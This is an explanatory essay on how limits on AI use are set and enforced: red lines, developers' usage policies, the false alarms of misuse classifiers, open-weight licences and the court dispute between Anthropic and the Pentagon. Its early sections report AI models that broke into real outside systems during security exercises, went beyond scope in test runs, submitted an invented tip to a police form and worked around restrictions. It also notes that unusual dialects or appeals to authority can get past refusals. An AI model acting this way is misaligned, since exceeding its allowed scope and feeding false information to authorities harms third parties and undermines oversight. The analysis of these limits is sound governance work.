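In security research, the owner's permission can distinguish an acceptable test from a forbidden attack, as it does under the cybercrime convention. Evidence about permission can also affect how a model behaves. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during security exercises. One model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. However, asking for proof of permission excludes some honest researchers,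 such as those who look for flaws in products whose makers would prefer not to know about them.

A well-intentioned public-health campaign may use fear, social pressure and messages tailored to each reader, as a fraudster would. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) notes that some manipulation has beneficial aims, such as when public bodies encourage healthy eating by having supermarkets place fruit and vegetables at eye level. Much other manipulation is also legal unless someone can prove a more serious harm.

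If good intentions were enough to make a use of AI acceptable, a health ministry could use it to invent patients who died after refusing a vaccine. A rule about methods would forbid this but allow a frightening message that is true and names its sender. The ministry might reply that the invented patients would save lives. That is a reason not to make all deception a red line, since a red line would apply however many lives the deception saved. It is a weaker reason for the deception itself, because people who discover it may stop believing the ministry's true warnings.

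A novel that describes a crime is better judged by what the text would enable a reader to do. A crime writer may need to know how a poisoner behaves at dinner and what the detective overlooks, but the plot rarely depends on the exact dose or how to obtain the poison. Whether the person asking is a novelist or a poisoner, a model can therefore help with the scene and leave out details that would work as instructions outside the book.

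Forbidden advice is easier to define for a single poisoning than for weapons of mass destruction. The council members at the World Economic Forum consider advice on such weapons hard to define because its effectiveness depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. A paragraph in a novel that adds atmosphere for most readers might give a trained chemist a missing step. For the most dangerous subjects, a developer may have to refuse some harmless requests, including some from honest novelists.

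### Harm that nobody requested

All these cases begin with a person who wants something, but Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes things the company's Claude models did on real websites, including some US government sites, without anyone asking for them. In one case, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company had told a model to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a police site about unsolved murders, and the model used the site's form to submit a tip indicating that it might have information about a case. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

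In other cases the models got round restrictions on data or exploited a basic software flaw. Anthropic calls most of the incidents "persistence", meaning that a model unable to complete a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping. It judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins during security exercises.

A limit on uses would not cover the false tip. An acceptable use policy can forbid customers to send false information to the police, but nobody in this case had tried to. A limit on capabilities would not help either, since filling in web forms is part of what makes an AI agent useful. A legislature could require people to supervise the agents they run, which would cover some careless experiments, but only where the operator could foresee what might go wrong. The most direct rule would limit behaviour, by requiring that a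 system not submit invented information to a public authority and that it stop when it meets a restriction. The Philadelphia police similarly said that technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement.

Showing that a system obeys such a rule is difficult, because it may behave well in one test and badly in the next. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which Britain's AI Security Institute asked a model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. A single run would have had about a four-in-five chance of showing nothing wrong. Even 43 clean runs would not have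 proved much, because a model that misbehaves 7% of the time would still complete 43 independent runs without a violation about one time in twenty.

Tests can also leave out the situation that matters. Before the break-ins it assessed in September, Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved within its permitted scope.

A red line allows no violations, but testing can at best show that violations are rare under the conditions tried. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* accepts that developers of current language models probably cannot prove compliance, but argues that they must then build systems whose safety they can prove. It compares them to the operators of nuclear plants, who must show extremely low failure rates before they start. Applying this requirement to every behaviour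 rule would keep today's models off the market over the possibility of even minor violations, such as submitting a false web form. The requirement is more reasonable for behaviours that cause irreversible harm. For less serious ones, a regulator could accept a low measured rate of violations, together with monitoring and a duty to repair the damage.

### Broad or narrow wording

The main argument for broad wording is that drafters can't foresee every harmful use. Few would have thought to write a rule about police tip forms, for example. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) points out that red lines written case by case must list every dangerous output, formulation and context, so developers add new ones only after the harm has appeared. Broad wording can also help when nobody knows where the danger begins. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*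 (2025), a draft treaty, would ban activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence, because it is uncertain when further progress would produce it.

One objection to broad wording is that someone has to decide what it covers, and may do so only after a company has acted. A developer cannot easily tell whether a new training method "materially" advances toward what the rule forbids. Cautious companies may then give up harmless research while bolder ones take the risk, and a government can choose to enforce the rule only against companies it dislikes.

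Narrow wording gives fair notice, which matters more as penalties become heavier. It also lets testers design an experiment and agree on the result. But a company can comply with a narrow rule and still defeat its purpose. A ban on copying weights, for example, does not cover a system that trains a smaller model to continue its work elsewhere. Supporters of narrow rules can answer that officials should add such cases as they find them. This is realistic for a technical annex that a regulator may revise, but much less so for a treaty that many states must renegotiate.

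A law could combine the two by stating a broad purpose and listing specific violations under it. Companies would face penalties immediately for the listed violations, but only after a warning from the regulator for anything else that conflicted with the purpose. This would give companies fair notice, but the first case of a new harm would go unpunished.

Governments have so far approached even the same risk differently. On loss of control, Schwab and colleagues found that ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates broadly reject systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales asks about limits on self-replication and a real-time kill switch, while India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models creates a duty not to proceed. No two of these rules share a threshold or trigger. A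 system that waits for human approval for every critical action could satisfy the Indian guidelines and still lack the kill switch that New South Wales asks about.

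## Limits set by the companies that build the models

Most people who use a general-purpose model have agreed to a list of forbidden uses, usually without reading it. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) is a typical contract between a company and its customers. It includes the company's acceptable use policy, and customers agree to it by accessing the service. Similarly, anyone who accesses or uses Llama 3, a Meta model that people can download, agrees to Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*.

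### How the terms reach deployers and users

A contract normally binds only those who agree to it, and a developer may never deal directly with the people who use its model through another company's product. Developers therefore hold that company responsible for its users. Google (2026) has its cloud customers promise not to break its rules or allow third parties to break them. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November 2026, applies to everyone who submits inputs to its Claude models, including the end users of products built on them. Customers are also responsible for what their AI agents do. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) require prior approval for services that pass on direct access to its models, but not for applications that only use a model to run their own features.

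Suppose a recruitment agency builds a tool on Claude that ranks job applicants. Anthropic treats this as a high-risk use. A qualified person with the authority to change the ranking must review it before the agency uses it, and the agency must tell applicants that it used AI. If the agency skips the review, Anthropic can cut off its access. A rejected applicant would usually have no claim under the agency's contract with Anthropic, and might not know it exists.

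The terms also shift responsibility from the developer to users. Klyman cites Meta's Llama licences, which require users to cover Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the model. He thinks users are poorly placed to bear some of this responsibility. It is fair to hold someone accountable for setting out to spread material that encourages self-harm, but not for asking a chatbot about self-harm while in distress.

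### What 30 policies had in common in 2024

Klyman's 2024 study remains a useful record of what developers forbade in the first years of commercial chatbots. He collected the policies that 30 developers had in place in April of that year. Nineteen were headquartered in the United States and three in China, and 12 of the 30 had published the weights of their main models.

He went through each policy line by line and took his categories from its wording. He counted bans on producing spam and on distributing it as one category. This gave him 127 distinct restrictions. For each developer, he then entered a 1 if the policy explicitly mentioned a restriction in nearly the same words and a 0 if it did not.

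The most common explicit bans were on misinformation and harassment, each in 26 policies. Bans on invasions of privacy, discrimination and the sexual abuse of children each appeared in 21. Only nine developers restricted political content, and only seven restricted weapons. Anthropic had the longest list, with 69 restrictions, while the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had six.

Klyman suggests that more policies named misinformation than child abuse material because some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to an assessment of harm. A more innocent explanation is that all 30 policies also prohibited illegal content, so a developer could leave out child abuse material without permitting it. For the same reason, the number of restrictions in a policy is a better measure of how specific it is than of how strict it is.

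To compare two developers, Klyman calculated the share of the 127 categories that both restricted or neither did. This measure makes short policies look alike. The Technology Innovation Institute had six restrictions and the American company Together had seven. Even if they had shared none, they would have differed on only 13 categories and agreed on the other 114, or 90%.

Low scores are more informative when both policies are long. Anthropic's agreement with Meta was below 60%, so their policies differed on at least 51 categories. Anthropic's longer list accounts for only 25 of those.

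These differences are a problem for deployers that offer models from several developers. Amazon's cloud service distributed models from seven developers, including Amazon, and Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six in less than 60% of categories. A deployer can build a separate enforcement system for each model or apply the strictest rule in each category to all of them. Klyman found little evidence that deployers were using the filters available to them to enforce developers' policies.

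Outsiders knew even less about enforcement by the developers themselves. Klyman reports that all ten leading developers in the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled at Stanford University, published what they permitted and prohibited. Only three disclosed how they enforced those rules, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them.

Companies have since published more about their procedures. Google says in its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page, that it uses automated systems and human review to look for misuse. Such descriptions do not include how many accounts a company closes or how often it makes mistakes.

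### Weapons, surveillance and political campaigning

The table compares five developers on three contested uses. The entries for DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and the weapons entries for Google and Meta describe each company's April 2024 terms.

| Developer | Weapons | Surveillance | Political campaigning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No design, production or testing; no software for targeting or firing | No tracking of people without their consent; no advice on whom to investigate or arrest | Allowed, unless it deceives people or suppresses turnout |
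| OpenAI | No development, procurement or use | No live biometric identification in public; police and intelligence work needs approval | No campaign messages at scale and no automated outreach |
| Google | No explicit ban, but none may facilitate terrorism or illegal activity | No tracking or monitoring of people without their consent | No specific ban |
| Meta | Explicit ban | No predictive policing, social scoring or mass collection of faces for recognition databases | No specific ban, though Llama's terms forbid disinformation |
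| DeepSeek | No explicit ban beyond a general one on illegal content | No specific ban that Klyman reports | No specific ban, but no content that subverts state power or harms national unity |

Google rewrote its policy in December 2024 and, in *We’re updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, described the change as a simplification that introduced no new policies, so Klyman's coding from April 2024 is probably still a fair guide. Google did add wording that allows exceptions for some educational, artistic, journalistic and academic work. Meta's surveillance entries are newer. According to Somantix Ledger's *The Rest*, a newsletter on changes to terms of service, Meta copied six prohibitions from the EU AI Act into its worldwide policy, which applied them to customers in countries whose parliaments had never voted on them.

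The DeepSeek entries show the influence of a different government. Both DeepSeek and Baidu, another Chinese company, forbade content that leaks state secrets, damages the honour of the state or undermines its religious policy. Klyman traced this wording to official Chinese guidance, which lists 31 risks that providers must guard against.

The two most detailed policies, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, differ in ways that matter to customers. For example, a police force might want to identify people in a recording of last week's demonstration. Anthropic's policy would forbid this, because it bans tracking people without their consent, whether live or using data collected earlier, and gives facial recognition as an example. It does let police and courts use Claude for legal research. OpenAI bans biometric identification in public spaces only when it happens in real time, so the ban would not cover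 a week-old recording. But OpenAI also reviews all law enforcement uses, so the police would still need its approval and could not tell from the policy alone whether they would get it.

OpenAI is stricter on campaigning. Its policy forbids "political campaigning", but a separate help page, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, defines this more narrowly. A campaign may use ChatGPT to write internal memos, analyse data, draft a speech for someone to deliver or brainstorm slogans. It may not use ChatGPT to produce emails, texts or advertisements at scale, to decide which voter should get which message, or to run a public chatbot. OpenAI also forbids using it to write messages for particular groups of voters, even if a person checks each one before it goes out. OpenAI says these limits give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

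*How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) described the same gap in June between the formal ban and what OpenAI would allow. A cautious campaign that read only the main policy might give up uses that OpenAI accepts.

A candidate who wants 20 versions of an honest email, each for a different group of voters, would break OpenAI's rules. Anthropic would now allow it, as long as the campaign had not tracked people without their consent. Bernard also found that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had no clear election policy. Because the rules differ, campaigners can choose between suppliers, so one company's ban mostly moves the work to another company's model.

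Private terms can override all these published rules. Anthropic may agree on different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate, and such terms were at issue in its dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions to approved partners for particular uses.

### How the rules changed in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's 2025 changes to its usage policy mainly concerned AI agents. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) cited new risks from models that can operate computers and write software, including abuse on a larger scale.

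The next revision responded more to what Anthropic had seen its customers do. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms that used Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites. Anthropic had already banned this, but the rules were spread over several sections, so it gathered them into one section on deceptive campaigns.

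One clause now bars customers from using Claude to set up networks of websites that look independent but all make the same claim. A company that wants an AI model to recommend its product can use this fairly new trick, hoping that search engines and AI systems will treat the sites as separate sources.

Other rules became looser. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) barred customers from lobbying and promoting candidates. The September 2025 version still prohibited personalised campaign targeting based on individual profiles. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the new version, which took effect nine days after the US midterm elections, dropped this ban. The new version also removed automatically generated articles for publication from the list of high-risk uses, so the rules for those uses no longer require publishers to have a human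 reviewer.

The most unusual addition is Anthropic's ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* reports that the company means the ban to cover only extreme cases, in which a user is repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose. Users may still swear at Claude when it breaks a program, write violent stories with it or test how it responds to abuse.

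Anthropic enforces this rule mainly by letting Claude end the conversation. The company introduced the feature in August 2025 as a last resort after repeated refusals have failed (Goa, 2026, *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*). Claude does not end a conversation if the user seems at risk of harming themselves or others. Anthropic has published no figures on how often Claude uses the feature.

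People disagree about whether there is anyone to protect. Goa notes that both Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, and Pope Leo XIV have rejected the idea that AI could be conscious. A legislature would probably have to settle, or at least debate, the question before it passed such a law, whereas a company can act on the possibility alone. Since the rule leaves ordinary uses alone, customers would lose little if the company were wrong.

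OpenAI's revision, in force since 20 November 2026, focuses most on competitors. Customers may not use OpenAI's models or their outputs to help train a substitute, whether by writing training tasks, grading answers or selecting data. OpenAI argues that such training can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. The ban also protects OpenAI's sales, and it applies even to rivals with excellent safeguards.

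### From refusal to appeal

In its early years, OpenAI checked applications built on its models before their release. According to the changelog in its usage policies, in October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval. The next month it dropped the requirement to register applications and turned to automated and manual monitoring. These changes allowed far more people to build on its models, but OpenAI now had to find violations among requests customers had already sent.

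Enforcement usually starts with the model, which developers train to refuse forbidden requests. Separate filters may also block an answer. Anthropic tells customers that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. Determined users can often get past both refusals and filters. Klyman cites research in which writing in an uncommon dialect or appealing to authority was enough to make a model break its developer's policy.

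Next, automated classifiers check users' requests and the model's answers for signs of misuse. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, in this case permitted and suspicious. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* describes combining classifiers with a team that investigates coordinated abuse.

Human investigators matter most when no single request looks forbidden, which can happen with the networks of fake accounts and invented news sites that Anthropic found. OpenAI also has a team of investigators and, as Bernard notes, regularly publishes reports on the influence operations it has detected and disrupted.

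A request to polish an opinion article is ordinary, and a classifier that processes only the article cannot detect that its named author does not exist. An investigator can compare accounts, look at where the text was published and identify who is behind it. That takes time, and closing the accounts does not undo what was already done with them.

A company that decides to act can choose from several penalties. Anthropic may warn a customer or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. When Anthropic and OpenAI find child sexual abuse material, they also report it to outside bodies.

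Anthropic lowered the threshold for these penalties in its latest revision. Rijo points out that the company previously acted if it learned that a customer had broken the policy, but may now act if it suspects a violation. The same revision added warnings and limits, which are milder than suspension. Acting on suspicion lets the company stop an attack before it is sure, but also exposes more innocent customers to penalties.

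A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal, and the company promises to work to correct it. But OpenAI writes the rules, detects alleged violations, imposes the penalties and hears the appeals. This may be good enough for a casual ChatGPT user, but a small firm whose product depends on the model could go out of business while it waits for an answer.

### Why most alarms are false

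Forbidden requests are rare, so even a good classifier's flags are mostly false alarms. Suppose users send a model 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are forbidden. A classifier that catches 95% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones would flag 95 forbidden requests and 9,999 innocent ones.

- It flags 95 of the 100 forbidden requests and misses five.
- It also flags 1% of the 999,900 innocent requests, which is 9,999.
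- Of the 10,094 flags in total, 95 are correct, or about 0.9%.

If the company closed an account every time a request was flagged, it would penalize users for about 105 innocent requests for each forbidden one. If a person spent one minute on each flag, reviewing the flags from a million requests would take 168 hours, or more than four working weeks.

Real violations can be even rarer. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, of 250,000 conversations analysed from one week, about 0.002% contained requests that broke the company's election rules. That is 20 in a million, a fifth of the rate in the example. Per million conversations, the same classifier would catch 19 of the 20 violations but also flag about 10,000 innocent conversations, so only about one flag in 530 would be right. Anthropic's figure could be too low, since people who run deceptive campaigns try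 to look like ordinary users.

The company has to reduce false alarms, because catching more of the forbidden requests would hardly help. Catching all of them would add only five correct flags in the first example. For half of the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent request in 10,500.

A second check could help get closer to this. If a second classifier with the same error rates examined only the flagged requests, it would also flag about 90 of the 95 forbidden ones and 100 of the 9,999 innocent ones, so nearly half of the requests flagged by both would be forbidden. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. In practice, they may well misclassify the same requests, especially if they were trained on similar examples.

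Looking at accounts instead of single requests also helps, but the company has to allow for heavy users. With a 1% false-alarm rate, an innocent customer who sends 100 requests has a 63% chance of at least one flag, but only about a 1 in 300 chance of five or more. Some customers, however, set off far more false alarms than others. A security researcher who tests software all day may trigger the classifier constantly and look more suspicious than a careful criminal. This is a good reason for programmes like Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, through which such customers can apply for adjusted safeguards.

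Companies should decide how to respond to a flag based on how much harm a false alarm would do. A user who is wrongly refused can rephrase the question, so a company might accept thousands of unnecessary refusals to stop a few dangerous answers about pathogens. It should have much better evidence before it closes an account or calls the police.

Enforcing these limits also reduces users' privacy. To find forbidden requests, a company has to examine permitted ones too, and every flag that goes to a reviewer may show a stranger someone's private conversation. Companies that forbid their customers to monitor people without consent treat acceptance of their terms as the customers' own consent to being monitored.

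### When the weights are public

A developer cannot take any of these steps after a refusal if its model runs on someone else's computer. Meta therefore depends largely on others to notice violations of its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which asks people to report them.

Even when a developer learns of a violation, it may have trouble enforcing the licence. Klyman writes that these licences rely on copyright, and that it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights. He also cites a legal analysis arguing that a developer cannot sue people who received the model from someone else, and that the first recipient has no duty to enforce the rules against them.

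Some developers attach no use restrictions to their models. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral model under a standard open-source licence, and xAI did the same with Grok-1. By the usual definition, an open-source licence can't restrict what people use the software for.

Yet the open developers in Klyman's study prohibited more than the closed ones, with an average of 24.5 restrictions compared with 20. He offers several explanations. One is that open developers use standard licences with long lists of restrictions. Another is that a developer has little to lose by adding a ban it cannot enforce, because it will rarely have to turn away a customer.

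The licence terms still influence companies that could be sued for breaching them. A bank's lawyers, for example, will read the licence and tell the bank to follow it. People who already intend to commit a crime are the most likely to ignore it.

A developer can instead change the model before publishing the weights, by leaving the relevant material out of the training data. Klyman reports that developers often filter their data to fit their policies. OpenAI, for example, reduced the amount of erotic content in the data for GPT-4, a closed model.

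Filtering may be less effective against cyberattacks, since a model that is good at programming can probably infer much about them from what it learned about software in general. But filtering affects everyone who downloads the model, including defenders and people who never read the licence, and nobody has to monitor them.

### Whether companies should be making these rules

The first argument for company rules is that companies see how people misuse their models. Anthropic could write a clause about networks of fake websites because it had seen customers use Claude to build fake accounts and news sites. A parliamentary committee would have had to learn of this from Anthropic. But knowing how people misuse a model is not enough to decide which uses a society should accept. Anthropic may have evidence that a campaign can send each voter a different message, but it has no special expertise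 on the democratic question of whether campaigns should do so, and OpenAI reached a different answer.

Companies can also act fast. Anthropic announced its new rules on 8 October and began to apply them five weeks later, while legislatures often need years. But much of that revision clarified existing rules. Speed matters most in enforcement. A company can close an account the same day, and it could do that just as well under a legislature's rules.

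According to the argument from freedom, a developer may decline to help build a weapon, even if the law allows the customer to build it, just as a printer may decline to print a pamphlet. The customer can go elsewhere. This justifies a developer in limiting its own involvement, including for reasons of conscience that others do not share, and does not depend on the developer knowing better.

This justification weakens as the alternatives disappear. If only a few companies offer models capable of a task, and all of them forbid it, they have in effect banned it. This is not generally the case for campaigning, because the companies' policies differ. It could be the case for advanced security work, where the best closed models are months ahead of the open ones and an independent researcher may depend on one company's approval.

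Critics reply that rules with such wide effects should come from people the public can remove from office. Customers can leave, but they rarely choose a chatbot for its acceptable use policy, and the people its users watch or deceive with it are often not customers. Defenders of company rules can answer that a company needs less of a mandate than a government because its policy only withholds a service, whereas a law can send someone to prison. That answer is fair when a model refuses to write a poem, but less convincing when the company withholds service from a firm that has built its product on the model.

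The second complaint is that some limits serve the companies' commercial interests. Klyman found that six of the 30 developers explicitly prohibited training other models on their outputs, and another 16 prohibited using their models to build a competing service. These rules may have some safety benefit, but a company would want them even if they had none. Company policies can also hinder safety research. Klyman cites a study of seven major developers, none of which gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from their policies, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for protection. OpenAI still lists "unsolicited safety testing" among its forbidden uses. The company has a reason for this, since an attacker could claim to be a tester, but the ban also gives it some control over who looks for its mistakes.

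Customers also have no vote when the rules change. In January 2024, according to Klyman, OpenAI reportedly deleted a line prohibiting "military and warfare" uses to make partnerships with armed forces easier. OpenAI's changelog entry for that month lists only clearer wording and more guidance for particular services, so someone who relied on it would have missed the most important change. A parliament can also reverse itself, but normally only by a public vote, after opponents have had a chance to object.

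Companies have tried to answer the complaint about their mandate by consulting the public. In a 2023 experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot's behaviour and vote on each other's proposals. Anthropic turned the results into written principles and trained a model on them. Only about half of the public's principles overlapped with those the company had written itself.

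The experiment showed that a developer can use public preferences to train a model, but it does much less to establish the developer's authority to set the rules. Anthropic decided whom to ask and which proposals to merge or leave out, and was free to ignore the outcome. All the participants were American, although people use the models around the world. They discussed how a model should behave but did not address what customers may do with it. Bernard reports that Anthropic has more recently worked with the same organisation and two others on a project about free expression.

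Consultation on acceptable use policies would be easier to organise, because it requires no training. A company could publish a draft, let customers and the people affected comment, and explain which objections it rejected and why, as regulators in many countries must do before they issue a rule. It could make urgent changes first, such as banning a newly discovered kind of attack, and consult on them afterwards. Anthropic announced its new campaigning rules five weeks before they took effect, which would have left time for comments, but it published them in their final form.

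## Whether a government customer may insist on every lawful use

Most customers accept a developer's acceptable use policy or go elsewhere. A national government is large enough to demand different terms. In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that all its AI suppliers accept a lawful-use clause, which would allow it any use the law permits. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions. The dispute reached two federal courts, which came to opposite conclusions about how the government had treated the company.

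### From a contract to an ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the department looser rules than it gave the public, and by January 2026 these allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The rules always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. The department did not treat these exclusions as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

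That autumn, the department told Anthropic that Claude could run on a new internal platform only if the company dropped all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two exclusions. In a 9 January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all the department's contracts for AI services.

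Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the surveillance exclusion by arguing that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He defended the weapons exclusion by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore mainly about who would decide whether Claude could be used for these purposes if the Pentagon's intention changed.

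On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise government systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives the government some power to direct private industry, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

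On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designations on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, who had written the department's risk assessment, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract, saying "we are very close here".

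### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue twice. The first, passed in 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Anthropic challenged the designation under that law before Lin in California. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) may review decisions under it, as Burke Kappler explains in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

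On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She held that the 2010 law is aimed at covert acts such as hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. Hegseth had also declared that no milder measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that he had considered one.

The department had mainly feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that once the department has installed a model, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could do the same, and that the department tests each new model before using it.

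Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, violating the constitutional right to free speech. Government lawyers argued that the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without criticizing it publicly. She was not persuaded, because the two exclusions had caused no trouble for two years and the penalties came the day after Amodei's statement. Michael had also complained in his assessment that the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

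The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

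On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the 2018 law does not require a hostile motive. They read "manipulate" to include a supplier controlling what a system does, so the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

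Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce contract terms that the department considers too restrictive.

| Question | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Which law did the court apply? | The 2010 law on defence purchasing (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | The 2018 law on supply chain security (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
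| What counts as a supply chain risk? | Covert acts by an adversary, such as sabotage | Control over how a system works, whatever the motive |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, it had prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |
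| What was the result? | Lin struck down the designation and the wider bans | The department may keep Claude out of its systems |

The different wording of the two laws explains only part of the disagreement. Both courts also considered why the government had acted, and reached opposite conclusions from largely the same events.

Neither court decided whether AI-assisted mass surveillance or autonomous weapons would be lawful, or whether a company should set limits on them. Lin accepted that the department may choose any supplier. Katsas wrote that the President and the Secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks", but that statement concerns the government's own systems and does not oblige a company to sell. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so the courts did not have to decide whether the government can force a developer to drop its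 limits.

For now, the surviving designation is enough to keep Claude out of the department's systems, including those its contractors supply. Lin's ruling blocks the broader measures: Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

Both rulings may change. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was expected to appeal Lin's decision.

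### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, as Huamani reported in *Judge* (2026). OpenAI accepted the lawful-use wording and reportedly agreed with the department on a "safety layer". Amodei, who was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract, dismissed this as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. xAI accepted the department's terms without conditions.

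The trade publication MeriTalk reported that by June the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic and was installing OpenAI and Google models on classified networks. Hegseth's memorandum requires the clause in every AI contract, so Google has presumably accepted it too.

A safety layer can block a request from an official who ignores a contractual exclusion, but it may also block a legitimate request at a critical moment. How much it limits the department depends on who controls it. If the department can have the layer changed whenever it blocks a lawful request, the layer adds no limit beyond the law, though it may still catch mistakes. Anthropic's contractual exclusions would have ruled out some lawful uses, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

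Anthropic's refusal changed which companies supply the department, but probably did little to change what the department can do, since competitors sell similar models.

### Whether lawful means acceptable

The argument for the clause can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. An elected government has a mandate to decide how to defend the country, and a company does not.
2. The law already forbids the worst uses.
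3. A supplier that can forbid lawful uses has a veto over military operations.
4. A supplier should therefore let the government use its model for every lawful purpose.

**The mandate.** Hegseth wrote that the President and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president and not Anthropic's board, but a mandate to run the armed forces does not by itself give the government a right to any particular company's work. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which is how a company normally declines a job.

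Congress did not vote on the lawful-use clause either. An appointed secretary introduced it by memorandum, and a successor could withdraw it the same way. Defenders of the clause can reply that Congress leaves most purchasing decisions to the executive and can overrule the ones it dislikes. The memorandum is therefore a legitimate purchasing policy, but a company that refuses the contract is not attacking democracy.

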